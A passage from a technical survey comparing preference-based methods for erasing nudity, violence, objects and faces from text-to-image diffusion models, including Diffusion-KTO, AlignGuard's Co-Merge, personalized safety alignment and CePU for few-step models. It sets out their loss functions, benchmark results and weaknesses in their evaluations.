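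The function $U$ turns the result into a utility. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues tried several shapes, including one that makes the method resemble Diffusion-DPO, and the sigmoid worked best. The sigmoid is steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides, so an image loses influence once the model has learned it, but also if the model is getting it badly wrong. This may help when some labels are mistaken. In erasure, the small risk is that an unwanted image that becomes much more likely during training would receive only a weak correction, whereas under NPO the correction would grow to nearly twice its initial strength.

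To erase chainsaws this way, a developer would label pictures of chainsaws undesirable and a varied collection of other pictures desirable. The pictures don't need to be paired, and the two collections can differ in size. Unlike NPO, the objective includes examples of what the model should keep drawing, but it doesn't specify what should appear when a user asks for a chainsaw.

Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues built Diffusion-KTO to make pictures more appealing, not to remove content. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable images, sorted using human votes. On five automatic measures, the resulting pictures beat those from Diffusion-DPO in 52% to 78% of comparisons, and people preferred them too. Discarding the pairs evidently did little harm for this purpose, but the votes covered a much wider range of pictures than a set of chainsaw photographs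 would.

### Forgetting only at some denoising steps

A later study, Park and Park's (2025) *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning*, used both DPO and KTO to make image models forget individual training images, such as a photograph of a person who asks for its deletion. Such a photograph has no safe counterpart either. For DPO, Park and Park used other training images as the preferred side, without matching them to the image being removed. For KTO, they treated those same images as desirable. They discuss NPO but did not test it.

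Park and Park mainly asked which denoising steps to train on. In a schedule of 1,000 steps, a model determines the coarse layout between steps 1,000 and 750, the content between 750 and 250, and the fine detail after that. They first trained a tiny model on points arranged in two half-moons, then trained it to stop generating a few of them. Training on the middle steps worked best, while training only on the fine-detail steps failed to remove the points and made the remaining output worse.

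They therefore used steps 250 to 750 for a face generator that takes no prompt. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they used steps 750 to 1,000, where a memorized prompt has the most influence. They also passed the prediction error through a low-pass filter, which removes fine texture, so that the loss affected only broad structure. Of the three filters they tested, the low-pass one preserved image quality best.

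The main experiment removed six celebrity photographs from the face generator. Park and Park added noise to each photograph up to step 250 or 500, let the model reconstruct it, and measured the result with SSCD, a similarity score for detecting copies. Lower is better, but a ruined picture also scores low. They therefore added a normalized version, which rescales the difference between the two pictures to a fixed size before comparing them. These are the results from step 250:

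| Loss | Steps and frequencies | FID (lower is better) | SSCD (lower is better) | Normalized SSCD (lower is better) | Aesthetic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | All | 359.8 | 0.131 | 0.548 | 3.08 |
| DPO | All | 20.6 | 0.369 | 0.404 | 5.13 |
| DPO | Selected | 21.2 | 0.344 | 0.332 | 5.61 |
| KTO | All | 23.5 | 0.363 | 0.366 | 5.36 |
| KTO | Selected | 23.6 | 0.373 | 0.340 | 5.47 |

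Gradient ascent has the lowest SSCD because it ruined the model, as its FID of 360 shows. Comparing it with DPO and KTO is not a fair test of the bounded losses, because those two methods also trained on images to keep and gradient ascent did not.

Selecting steps and frequencies improved the normalized score and the aesthetic score for both preference losses but slightly worsened FID. KTO's gains at step 250 were modest, and its plain SSCD got slightly worse. From step 500 the improvements were larger, with the aesthetic score rising from 5.06 to 6.14 for DPO and from 5.88 to 6.27 for KTO.

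The evidence is weaker for generators like Stable Diffusion, which work on compressed images. Park and Park repeated the experiment on a face generator of this type, but their table has the same three scores in three different places in the DPO and KTO rows. At least two of these entries must be copying errors, so those rows are not reliable evidence. They also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 memorized prompts and, in a smaller experiment, on nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell. Selecting the steps made forgetting faster and more complete in both experiments, but they used the loss from SISS, an earlier method for removing individual images, rather than DPO or KTO.

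To remove an object, a developer could still try concentrating training on steps 750 to 1,000, where the object's name has the most influence. This might clash with DUO's retention term, which holds the model's output steady at the last of those steps. The term uses no prompt, so the conflict may be mild, but neither team tested the combination.

### Ten objects in a four-step model

The most direct test on objects comes from Patel and colleagues, who made a one-sided version of CePU. They dropped the preferred image from the preference loss and kept the retention term, so the objective became

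$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta^{C}(x_t^-, c^-)\big)\Big] + \lambda L_{\text{RET}}$$

Here $\Delta^C$ is the change in CePU's consistency error, which replaces the noise-prediction error in few-step models. The images to forget and the images to keep no longer had to match, so Patel and colleagues generated them separately, 90 per class, from prompts such as "a picture of" followed by the class name.

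They used the ten classes of Imagenette, a small image-recognition dataset that includes chainsaws, churches and French horns. For each class, they trained DreamShaper-V8-LCM to forget that class and keep the other nine. A classifier then checked whether new images showed the requested object. The harmonic mean in the table combines the share of target images that the classifier did not recognize with its accuracy on the other nine classes. FADE is a 2025 method whose objective includes a term for protecting concepts close to the erased one.

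| Method | Target accuracy (lower is better) | Accuracy on other classes (higher is better) | Harmonic mean (higher is better) | LPIPS on other classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.08% | 62.19% | 45.54 | 0 |
| One-sided CePU | 0% | 60.85% | 75.66 | 0.09 |
| FADE | 0.08% | 59.29% | 74.42 | 0.12 |
| UCE | 6.74% | 58.45% | 71.86 | 0.29 |
| One-sided DUO | 14.52% | 61.72% | 71.68 | 0.06 |
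| One-sided AlignGuard | 17.52% | 59.42% | 69.08 | 0.24 |
| One-sided Diffusion-DPO | 9.08% | 51.96% | 66.12 | 0.33 |
| ESD-u | 1.38% | 36.76% | 53.55 | 0.33 |

CePU removed every target class and lost only 1.3 points of accuracy on the others. Its lead over FADE is small but consistent: it preserved the other classes at least as well as FADE in all ten runs. UCE's reported LPIPS is probably too high, because its score for five of the ten classes matches another baseline's to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The remaining five average 0.21.

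The task varied more across classes than the average target accuracy suggests. The classifier recognized only 19% of the original model's chainsaws, 18% of its churches and 8% of its cassette players, so there was little to remove in those classes. On cassette players, the original model already had a harmonic mean of 78, higher than CePU's average. French horns and golf balls are better tests because the original model drew them recognizably at least 99% of the time. CePU reduced recognition of both to zero, while one-sided DUO still drew a recognizable golf ball 55% of the time.

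The retention results are also limited because they cover only the nine classes that CePU's retention term protected during training. The test prompts differed only slightly from the training prompts, using "Image of" in place of "a picture of". The experiment therefore shows that CePU preserves the classes a developer lists, but it doesn't show what happens to other content. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the preference loss. Diffusion-DPO has no retention term and DUO's uses only pure noise, so part of CePU's advantage may come from training on pictures of the nine retained classes.

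Patel and colleagues also used CePU to remove German Shepherds and checked five similar breeds. Accuracy on German Shepherds fell from 98% to zero, while average accuracy on the other breeds fell only from 79.0% to 77.8%. With FADE, that average fell to 75.3%. The two methods differed most on the Malinois, which looks much like a German Shepherd. CePU left accuracy on this breed almost unchanged at 35%, while FADE reduced it from 35% to 22%. According to the paper's description of the set-up, the retention set also included these five breeds.

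### What appears in the object's place

A target accuracy of zero means that the classifier no longer recognizes the object, which would also be true of a blank or garbled image. In the breed test, the LPIPS between the original model's images and CePU's on prompts for a German Shepherd was 1.20, far above even ESD-u's 0.48 on SD-Turbo. The new images were therefore extremely different from the old ones, but not necessarily good pictures of something else.

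This uncertainty may be acceptable for many objects, but it matters more when the nearest alternative is also harmful. A model that no longer generates pistols might generate rifles instead, and the one-sided loss would be just as low. A developer can guard against this by checking what the model now produces for the erased word, and by scoring the quality of those images separately from whether the object is gone.

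An arbitrary counterpart can be worse than none. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models trained to prefer "I don't know" began giving that answer to commonsense questions too. Similarly, AlignGuard's black images lowered the quality of ordinary pictures. A closely matched counterpart avoids this problem, so there is little reason to drop it when erasing nudity. For objects, no published experiment has compared a carefully chosen counterpart with a one-sided loss on the same model, so it is unknown how much leaving out the counterpart hurts the results.

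## Covering many kinds of unsafe content in one model

A developer preparing a model for release usually wants to remove several kinds of unsafe content. DUO and AlignGuard both train several adapters and merge them, because training one adapter on pairs for every kind of content caused problems.

### Why one adapter struggles

Violent images can show a bleeding man, a man with a gun or a horror scene. These share few visual features, so their preference pairs push the same weights in different directions. Context matters too, because a knife in a kitchen is harmless. Liu and colleagues noticed that performance fell as they added concepts, and suspected that the task had become too complex for one adapter. They reasoned that images within a single category vary less, which should make the harmful pattern easier to find.

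In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured a similar conflict in Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which needs no training. SLD steers each denoising step away from a list of unsafe keywords, much as a negative prompt does. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, classifiers flagged 67.2% of the images from a set of sexual prompts. Steering away from sexual content alone cut this to 3.2%, but steering away from all categories at once cut it only to 48.8%. Steering away from hate alone raised it to 72.4%. The directions for different categories partly cancel when SLD combines them. SLD adjusts noise predictions instead of weights, so this is only indirect evidence about adapters.

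### DUO's four adapters for violence

Park and colleagues found violence hard to remove from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a single LoRA adapter. They therefore trained separate adapters for blood, suffering, guns and horror, partly to stabilize training, and merged the four into one violence adapter. The merged adapter was still less effective at blocking attacks than the nudity adapter. They attributed this to violence being a more abstract and complex concept.

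The DUO paper reports no scores for a single violence adapter and gives no formula for merging the adapters, so it's unclear how much splitting violence across several adapters helped. It also tests nudity and violence in separate models, so it doesn't show how well DUO would handle both at once.

### AlignGuard's experts and Co-Merge

AlignGuard applies the same idea to whole categories of unsafe content. Liu and colleagues used the same two-term preference loss to train one LoRA, which they call a safety expert, for each of the seven categories in CoProV2, their dataset of paired captions and images. Training all seven takes roughly 14 hours for Stable Diffusion and 126 for SDXL on one graphics card.

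Attaching all seven experts at once can make them interfere with one another, and running them separately multiplies the cost of every image. Liu and colleagues instead built a single adapter from parts of the seven, with a procedure they call Co-Merge:

1. Draw 100 unsafe prompts from the training data, spread evenly over the categories.
2. Run each prompt through the model seven times, with a different expert attached each time.
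3. At each unit of the adapter (a neuron, in the paper's terms), compare the absolute values of the seven experts' activations and give one point to the expert with the largest.
4. After the last prompt, fill each unit of the merged adapter with the weights of the expert that has the most points there.

Here is an invented example with three experts and four units. For one violent prompt, the activations might be:

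| Unit | Violence expert | Sexual expert | Hate expert | Point goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.4 | Violence |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.3 | Sexual |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Violence |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Hate |

After six prompts, two from each category, the points might be:

| Unit | Violence expert | Sexual expert | Hate expert | Merged adapter uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Violence |
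| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Sexual |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Violence |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Hate |

The merged adapter takes units 1 and 3 from the violence expert, unit 2 from the sexual expert and unit 4 from the hate expert. The merge discards the experts' other weights, including the hate expert's weights at unit 3, although that expert had the strongest response there for two of the six prompts.

Averaging the experts would avoid such losses but weaken the response. At unit 2, Co-Merge keeps the sexual expert's activation of −0.6 for the first prompt, whereas averaging gives about −0.07 because the other two experts' positive values nearly cancel it.

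The procedure needs few prompts. With 10 instead of 100, the inappropriate probability rose from 0.07 to 0.08, and the CLIP score rose by a point. Liu and colleagues advise folding the merged adapter into the model's weights and publishing only the result, so that users can't simply detach the adapter. This protects a new model, but anyone can still download the original Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Do the experts specialize?

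Liu and colleagues tested every expert on every category with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives inappropriate probabilities, where lower is better.

| Adapter | On its own category | Average over all seven |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.51 |
| Hate | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Harassment | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Violence | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Self-harm | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Sexual | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Shocking | 0.19 | 0.18 |
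| Illegal activity | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| One adapter trained on everything | – | 0.20 (printed as 0.16) |
| Seven experts, merged | – | 0.07 |

The paper reports an average of 0.16 for the single adapter, but the adapter's scores on the seven categories range from 0.16 to 0.22 and average about 0.20. Uneven category sizes can't plausibly explain the difference, since six of the seven scores are above 0.16. By the corrected average, the single adapter did worse than five of the experts, which were each trained on only one category.

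The merged adapter is clearly the safest, but the results in the table give reason to doubt the explanation for its success. Co-Merge is based on the assumption that different categories depend on different neurons. Yet the hate expert did better than the matching expert in five of the six other categories, including sexual content, where it scored 0.11 against the sexual expert's 0.16. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories overlap, because violence and self-harm both involve blood and hateful captions may contain sexual slurs. If so, the experts' skills are less separate than assumed.

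Co-Merge may work partly because it selects the strongest response at every unit, which probably makes the merged adapter change the model more than any one expert does. Scaling up the hate expert or training the single adapter for longer would test this, but Liu and colleagues report neither. The experts trained for 2,000 steps each, or 14,000 in total, so a single adapter with only 2,000 steps would have had far less training.

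They did compare Co-Merge with four general methods for merging models:

| Merging method | How it combines the experts | Inappropriate probability | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git Re-Basin | Reorders units to match, then averages | 0.30 | 69.98 | 33.40 |
| Task Vectors | Adds the weight changes together | 0.25 | 179.60 | 4.80 |
| Model Soups | Averages the weights | 0.14 | 69.83 | 33.40 |
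| TIES | Drops small changes and settles conflicts of sign | 0.09 | 79.79 | 28.85 |
| Co-Merge | Picks one expert per unit | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

Plain averaging barely changed ordinary pictures, but it was no safer than the hate expert alone. TIES was nearly as safe as Co-Merge but reduced quality much more. Task Vectors ruined the model, leaving it with a CLIP score of 4.80. Users of that method normally scale the sum, so a smaller scaling factor might have prevented this.

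### The main benchmark, and what the baselines received

Liu and colleagues compared the merged adapter with three other methods on three sets of prompts: the CoProV2 test prompts, I2P, and Unsafe Diffusion, which has 932 human-written prompts. AlignGuard has an advantage on CoProV2 because a language model wrote the test prompts in the same way as the training prompts.

The baselines had much less to work with. AlignGuard trained on CoProV2's captions and images, while the baselines in the main comparison received only the names of the seven categories. In a second comparison, Liu and colleagues gave them the names of all 723 concepts. These are the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

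| Method | Names or data given | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| SLD | 7 names | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 71.45 | 32.24 |
| SLD | 723 names | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 72.48 | 32.49 |
| UCE | 7 names | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| UCE | 723 names | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 245.36 | 3.06 |
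| ESD-u | 7 names | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| ESD-u | 723 names | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 117.29 | 19.01 |
| AlignGuard | Captions and images | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

AlignGuard also worked on larger models. On CoProV2, it cut the inappropriate probability from 0.51 to 0.12 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 0.49 to 0.09 for SDXL.

With the longer list of names, UCE and ESD-u produced fewer flagged images, but mainly because they could no longer generate images properly. This supports the claim that AlignGuard can handle many more concepts than these baselines, but it doesn't show that the preference loss is responsible, because no baseline was trained on the same images. It would be fairer to train a different image-based method on CoProV2, and to also try the word-based methods with a few dozen well-chosen names instead of seven or 723.

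Much of AlignGuard's original lead over SLD came from SLD's weaker setting. Liu and colleagues ran SLD at medium strength. Xiang and colleagues later ran it at maximum strength on Stable Diffusion 1.5, next to AlignGuard's official code. Classifiers then flagged fewer of SLD's images than AlignGuard's on I2P (12.7% against 13.7%) and Unsafe Diffusion (15.7% against 16.7%). AlignGuard had fewer images flagged on CoProV2 (4.2% against 7.1%) and, narrowly, on T2VSafetyBench (24.0% against 25.2%). It also kept better image quality, with a CLIP score of 30.6 against 29.2. Still, SLD acts during generation, so anyone running an open model can switch it off.

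Xiang and colleagues also improved SLD by having it steer away from one category at each denoising step, the one whose direction best matches the prompt's. This lowered the share of flagged images to 10.2% on I2P and 9.8% on Unsafe Diffusion, both lower than AlignGuard's. Co-Merge instead chooses once for each unit and uses that choice for every prompt.

AlignGuard may also degrade ordinary pictures more than the first benchmark indicated. In *SPOT*, Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026) report that AlignGuard raised FID on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 32.3 to 38.8, an increase of 6.5 points, compared with the 1.2 points that Liu and colleagues found. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found for several other safety methods that FID and the CLIP score can both miss errors in the number or color of objects.

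### When users disagree about what is unsafe

AlignGuard applies one standard to everybody. A medical teacher may need accurate anatomy that a parent would want to block for a small child. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, made the preferred image depend on the user. Their method, PSA, follows three rules:

- If the prompt is safe, the safe image is preferred.
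- If the prompt is unsafe and the user bans its category, the safe image is preferred.
- If the prompt is unsafe and the user allows its category, the unsafe image is preferred.

The first two rules match the two terms of AlignGuard's loss. The third reverses the pair. With $u$ for the user and $p$ for the prompt, the loss is Diffusion-DPO with one more input:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big(\Delta(x_t^+, p, u) - \Delta(x_t^-, p, u)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

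A language model turns a short description of the user into a vector. A small added branch in each cross-attention layer takes this vector as input, and the layer adds the branch's output to its normal output. The original weights stay frozen. Each user needs 16 KB of storage, and generation slows by about 6%.

The users are not real. Lei and colleagues sampled the age, gender, religion and health of 1,000 imaginary people and had GPT-4.1-mini infer what each would ban or allow in seven categories. Their dataset, Sage, contains 44,100 preference pairs, with images from FLUX.1-dev. They then tested five profiles, from a 35-year-old man who bans only non-consensual content to a five-year-old girl for whom everything is banned. The table shows inappropriate probabilities on Sage's prompts:

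| Model | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.505 | 0.580 |
| AlignGuard, retrained on Sage | 0.430 | 0.465 |
| PSA, most permissive profile | 0.256 | 0.390 |
| PSA, strictest profile | 0.203 | 0.096 |

The profile makes a large difference on SDXL but little difference on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where even the man who allows almost everything gets about half as many flagged images as from the original model. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, PSA behaves more like a general safety method than a personal one.

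AlignGuard's result here is much weaker than on its own benchmark, possibly because of the reversed pairs. If the retraining included them, AlignGuard would have been trained on contradictory preferences, since it has no input that identifies the user.

Lei and colleagues also found that SDXL's pictures scored higher for visual appeal under the permissive profile than in the original model. Training on pictures from FLUX.1-dev, a stronger generator, is a more likely reason than the one they give. They credit the relaxing of overcautious limits, but the original SDXL had no such limits in this test.

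In a direct test of personalization, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each image avoided everything the user banned and still showed the allowed content that the prompt requested. PSA on SDXL passed 68.4% of the time, and 65.2% for users not seen in training. The best alternative, AlignGuard with a language model rewriting prompts for each user, passed 57.2%. The judge agreed with the majority of three human experts in 84% of the 120 cases checked.

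On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the full PSA method passed 64.3% of the time, compared with 51.2% for a version that saw only the lists of banned and allowed categories and 38.4% for one that saw only demographic details. The benefit of adding demographics may not carry over to real people, because the language model had derived the preferences from those same details. Lei and colleagues warn that inferring preferences from demographics can stereotype users. They recommend letting people set their own limits, with a fixed minimum standard for everyone that covers material such as child sexual abuse imagery.

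PSA can enforce a user's limits only if somebody else controls the profile, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can enter the most permissive one. A hosted service could also adjust its standard without training. In Lee and colleagues' SPOT, a language model rewrites risky prompts and a vision-language model checks the resulting image against a threshold that the operator can change at any time.

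## Applying the method to models that generate in a few steps

The losses in Diffusion-DPO, DUO and AlignGuard were designed for ordinary diffusion models, but many models now in use are few-step versions. A 50-step image with classifier-free guidance takes 100 runs of the network, while an image from a four-step model that needs no guidance takes four. Ziv and Sharif (*Haste Makes Waste?*, 2026) note that developers routinely ship few-step models as direct replacements for the slower originals.

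Developers make few-step models by distillation. They usually copy the ordinary model, called the teacher, and train the copy, called the student, to do in one large step what the teacher does in many. The method in *Latent Consistency Models* (2023) trains the student to predict the same finished picture from a noisy image and from a slightly less noisy version of it. Adversarial distillation, the method behind SD-Turbo and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, adds a second network that pushes the student towards realistic pictures.

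A distilled student model can be less safe than its teacher. Ziv and Sharif gave both kinds of model 1,000 prompts for nudity. NudeNet flagged 24.3% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 32.3% of those from its four-step student, Turbo. They also distilled FLUX.1-dev themselves, and the flagged share rose from 25.6% to 32.8%, although they had removed likely unsafe images from the training data. But when Patel and colleagues distilled Stable Diffusion 1.5, detections on the I2P prompts barely changed, from 291 to 290.

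### Erasing first and distilling afterwards

A developer could erase the unsafe content from the ordinary model and then distil the result. The main drawback is the computing time. Patel and colleagues cite 32 GPU-hours for latent consistency distillation and 36 hours on 72 GPUs, or about 2,600 GPU-hours, for another method. The developer would have to distil the model again to remove anything else later. Outsiders may not have the ordinary model at all, since the makers of FLUX.1-schnell, a popular fast model, haven't disclosed which model they distilled.

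The erasure also may not survive distillation, because distillation is further training, which can bring erased concepts back. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues found this effect of further training in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024). The risk depends on the erasure method. In *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information*, further training clearly revived an erased artistic style in models treated with two earlier methods, SalUn and SDD, but only slightly in models treated with the paper's own method.

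Two direct tests of erasing before distillation disagree. Ziv and Sharif erased nudity from FLUX.1-dev with EraseAnything, a method for flow-matching models, and then distilled it. The student produced more nudity than the erased teacher. Patel and colleagues used DUO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, distilled the result for 24 hours on four GPUs, and compared it with a model that they had distilled first and then treated with CePU:

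| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | NudeNet detections on I2P | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 291 | 0.317 |
| Erased | 21 | 0.313 |
| Erased, then distilled | 20 | 0.303 |
| Distilled | 290 | 0.302 |
| Distilled, then erased | 19 | 0.302 |

In this test, the erasure survived distillation, and erasing before or after distillation made almost no difference to safety or quality. Erasing the distilled model took 15 minutes on one GPU. The test therefore supports erasing last only because it takes less compute.

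A developer can also train an erasing adapter on the teacher and attach it to the student, provided that both have the same architecture. In Ziv and Sharif's tests with EraseAnything, this approach came closest to matching the erased teacher's safety. *Score Forgetting Distillation* (2024) combines distillation and erasure by training the fast generator with both a distillation loss and a forgetting loss. This method needs no real images, but the developer still has to run a distillation.

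### The argument against noise-prediction error

Patel and colleagues argue that preference losses suit few-step models poorly because the noise-prediction error no longer tracks what the model draws. In an ordinary diffusion model, the predicted noise implies a finished picture:

$$f_\theta(x_t) = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Substituting $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$ gives

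$$\|x_0 - f_\theta(x_t)\|_2^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The left side is the image error, the squared distance between the true image and the predicted one. At $\alpha_t = 0.5$ the two errors are equal, and at $\alpha_t = 0.1$ the image error is nine times the noise error. The ratio of the two errors depends only on the noise level, so at any timestep, a change to the weights that lowers one error also lowers the other.

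A latent consistency model calculates its picture differently. Writing $F_\theta$ for the ordinary formula above, its output is

$$f_\theta(x_t) = c_{\text{skip}}(t)\,x_t + c_{\text{out}}(t)\,F_\theta(x_t)$$

At zero noise, $c_{\text{skip}}$ is 1 and $c_{\text{out}}$ is 0, so the model returns a clean image unchanged. The identity holds only where $c_{\text{skip}} = 0$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 1$. Elsewhere, the output would still contain some of the noisy input even if the network predicted the noise perfectly, so a loss based on noise errors would no longer measure the picture's quality.

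How much this matters depends on the coefficients. The Diffusers library, which Patel and colleagues used, sets $c_{\text{skip}}(t) = 0.25/((10t)^2 + 0.25)$ by default. At timestep 20, the lowest that CePU trains on, $c_{\text{skip}}$ is about 0.000006, and it shrinks as the noise increases. If Patel and colleagues kept the default, the identity held almost exactly throughout training, and the altered formula can't explain why the older losses did worse.

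Their second argument is more promising. Even the image error, which doesn't depend on how the model calculates its output, gave poor results in their example pictures. They attribute this to how the error is measured, which is one timestep at a time, so it doesn't capture the agreement between the model's predictions across timesteps that makes fast generation possible.

Another reason may be that a consistency model's error partly reflects chance rather than how likely the model is to draw a given kind of picture. Given a very noisy image, an ordinary model predicts a blurry average of the pictures that could lie behind the noise, whereas a consistency model predicts one sharp picture, which may not match the one in the training pair. Patel and colleagues don't measure this effect.

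### How CePU measures preference

CePU stands for Consistency-Enforced Preference-Driven Unlearning. It compares the model's predictions at neighboring noise levels. Choose timesteps $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_m = t$ and let $\delta_j$ be the difference between two neighboring predictions of the finished picture:

$$\delta_j = f_\theta(x_{t_j}) - f_\theta(x_{t_{j-1}})$$

Because the model returns a clean image unchanged, these differences add up to the difference between the predicted picture and the true one. With three steps, for example, the sum is $(f_3 - f_2) + (f_2 - f_1) + (f_1 - x_0)$, and everything cancels except $f_3 - x_0$. Squaring the sum gives

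$$\|f_\theta(x_t) - x_0\|_2^2 = \sum_{j} \|\delta_j\|_2^2 + 2\sum_{j<k} \delta_j \cdot \delta_k$$

If the model's uncertainty about the finished picture is Gaussian, the preference reward is proportional to how far the model's error in predicting that picture has fallen below the reference model's. This error can be split into two sums. The first is easy to estimate because each term needs only two neighboring timesteps. CePU drops the second, which involves every pair of steps and so has 1,225 products when there are 50 steps.

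Patel and colleagues call the result a heuristic surrogate and show that it can have the wrong sign. Suppose there are two steps and the picture is a single number. The reference model's differences are 0 and 1, so it misses the true value by 1. The fine-tuned model's differences are 1 and −1, which cancel, so it reproduces the true value exactly. But the sum of squared differences rises from 1 to 2, so CePU would score the fine-tuned model as worse.

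The image error is at most $m$ times the first sum, so reducing the differences on the safe image brings the model's prediction closer to it. Training increases the differences on the unsafe image, but large differences can still cancel, so there is no matching guarantee that the prediction moves away from that image. The evidence for that half of the loss is only experimental.

The change in consistency error since the start of training is

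$$\Delta^{C}(x_t, c) = \|f_\theta(x_t, c) - f_\theta(x_s, c)\|_2^2 - \|f_{\text{ref}}(x_t, c) - f_{\text{ref}}(x_s, c)\|_2^2, \qquad s = t - 20$$

The gap of 20 timesteps comes from *Latent Consistency Models*. CePU puts this quantity where Diffusion-DPO has the change in noise-prediction error, and uses the unsafe prompt for both images:

$$L_{\text{C-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big(\Delta^{C}(x_t^+, c^-) - \Delta^{C}(x_t^-, c^-)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

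A retention term covers the safe image with its own safe prompt, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight:

$$L_{\text{CePU}} = L_{\text{C-DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(x_t^+, c^+) - f_{\text{ref}}(x_s^+, c^+)\|_2^2$$

One update works as follows:

1. Draw a random timestep $t$ and add the same noise to an image at two strengths, $t$ and $t - 20$.
2. Have the fine-tuned model predict the finished picture from both versions. Treat the prediction from the less noisy version as a fixed target, so that only the other one produces a gradient.
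3. Square the difference and subtract the same quantity for the frozen reference model.
4. Do this for both images of the pair and compute the preference loss.
5. Add the retention term and update the adapter.

The retention term is not quite zero at the start because the reference model's predictions differ slightly between the two noise levels. In effect, this term continues consistency training on harmless pictures while the other term removes unsafe content.

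### Results for nudity

Patel and colleagues trained each preference method for 500 updates, using rank-32 adapters that don't modify the cross-attention layers. They tested SD-Turbo and two latent consistency models, DreamShaper-V8-LCM and its predecessor V7, all at four steps. None of the six sets of test prompts appeared in training. PSO, in the table below, is an earlier preference method for few-step models. Its developers didn't intend it for erasure. The LPIPS scores are for harmless prompts.

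| Method | $\beta$ | V8 detections | V8 LPIPS | SD-Turbo detections | SD-Turbo LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 3,120 | 0 | 876 | 0 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 100 | 260 | 0.077 | 60 | 0.157 |
| DUO | 100 | 301 | 0.054 | 98 | 0.084 |
| PSO | 100 | 158 | 0.107 | 143 | 0.090 |
| AlignGuard | 100 | 217 | 0.101 | 16 | 0.137 |
| CePU | 500 | 130 | 0.083 | 6 | 0.079 |

CePU left the fewest detections on both models. On V8, most of the remaining detections came from MMA-Diffusion, an attack that supplies two of the six prompt sets. Its prompts accounted for 266 of DUO's 301 detections and 112 of CePU's 130. On I2P, DUO left only 12 of the original 744 detections.

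The values of $\beta$ in the table differ because $\beta$ multiplies a different kind of error in CePU, so the same number doesn't mean the same strength. A fairer comparison is between settings that changed harmless pictures by similar amounts:

| Model | Method | $\beta$ | LPIPS | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamShaper-V8-LCM | PSO | 250 | 0.035 | 1,603 |
| | AlignGuard | 250 | 0.030 | 1,487 |
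| | CePU | 1,000 | 0.035 | 225 |
| SD-Turbo | PSO | 250 | 0.037 | 503 |
| | AlignGuard | 250 | 0.036 | 311 |
| | CePU | 1,000 | 0.040 | 66 |
| DreamShaper-V7-LCM | DUO | 100 | 0.041 | 302 |
| | AlignGuard | 100 | 0.042 | 255 |
| | CePU | 500 | 0.033 | 202 |

CePU's advantage is much larger on V8 and SD-Turbo than in the first table, but it is modest on V7. On V8, CePU left about a seventh as many detections as PSO for the same amount of change.

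CePU also kept its lead on the I2P prompts when SD-Turbo generated images in one or two steps instead of four. This is useful because Ziv and Sharif found that the number of steps affects safety. Cutting FLUX.1-dev from 50 steps to 16 raised the share of images that NudeNet flagged from 25.6% to 28.1%.

### Results for celebrity faces

For the second test, Patel and colleagues removed a celebrity from each model and used a face classifier to check for that person in 64 new images. They also checked images of four other celebrities, such as Scarlett Johansson and Bradley Cooper. The retention term trained only on pictures of unnamed people, so this tests whether the damage spread to faces that nobody had listed for protection. These are the recognition rates after removing Angelina Jolie:

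| Method | V8: Jolie | V8: others | V7: Jolie | V7: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.94% | 67.97% | 79.69% | 69.14% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0% | 8.59% | 25.00% | 45.71% |
| DUO | 0% | 26.17% | 28.12% | 42.19% |
| AlignGuard | 0% | 32.81% | 34.38% | 54.30% |
| FADE | 0% | 23.05% | 0% | 43.36% |
| CePU | 0% | 55.08% | 18.75% | 49.61% |

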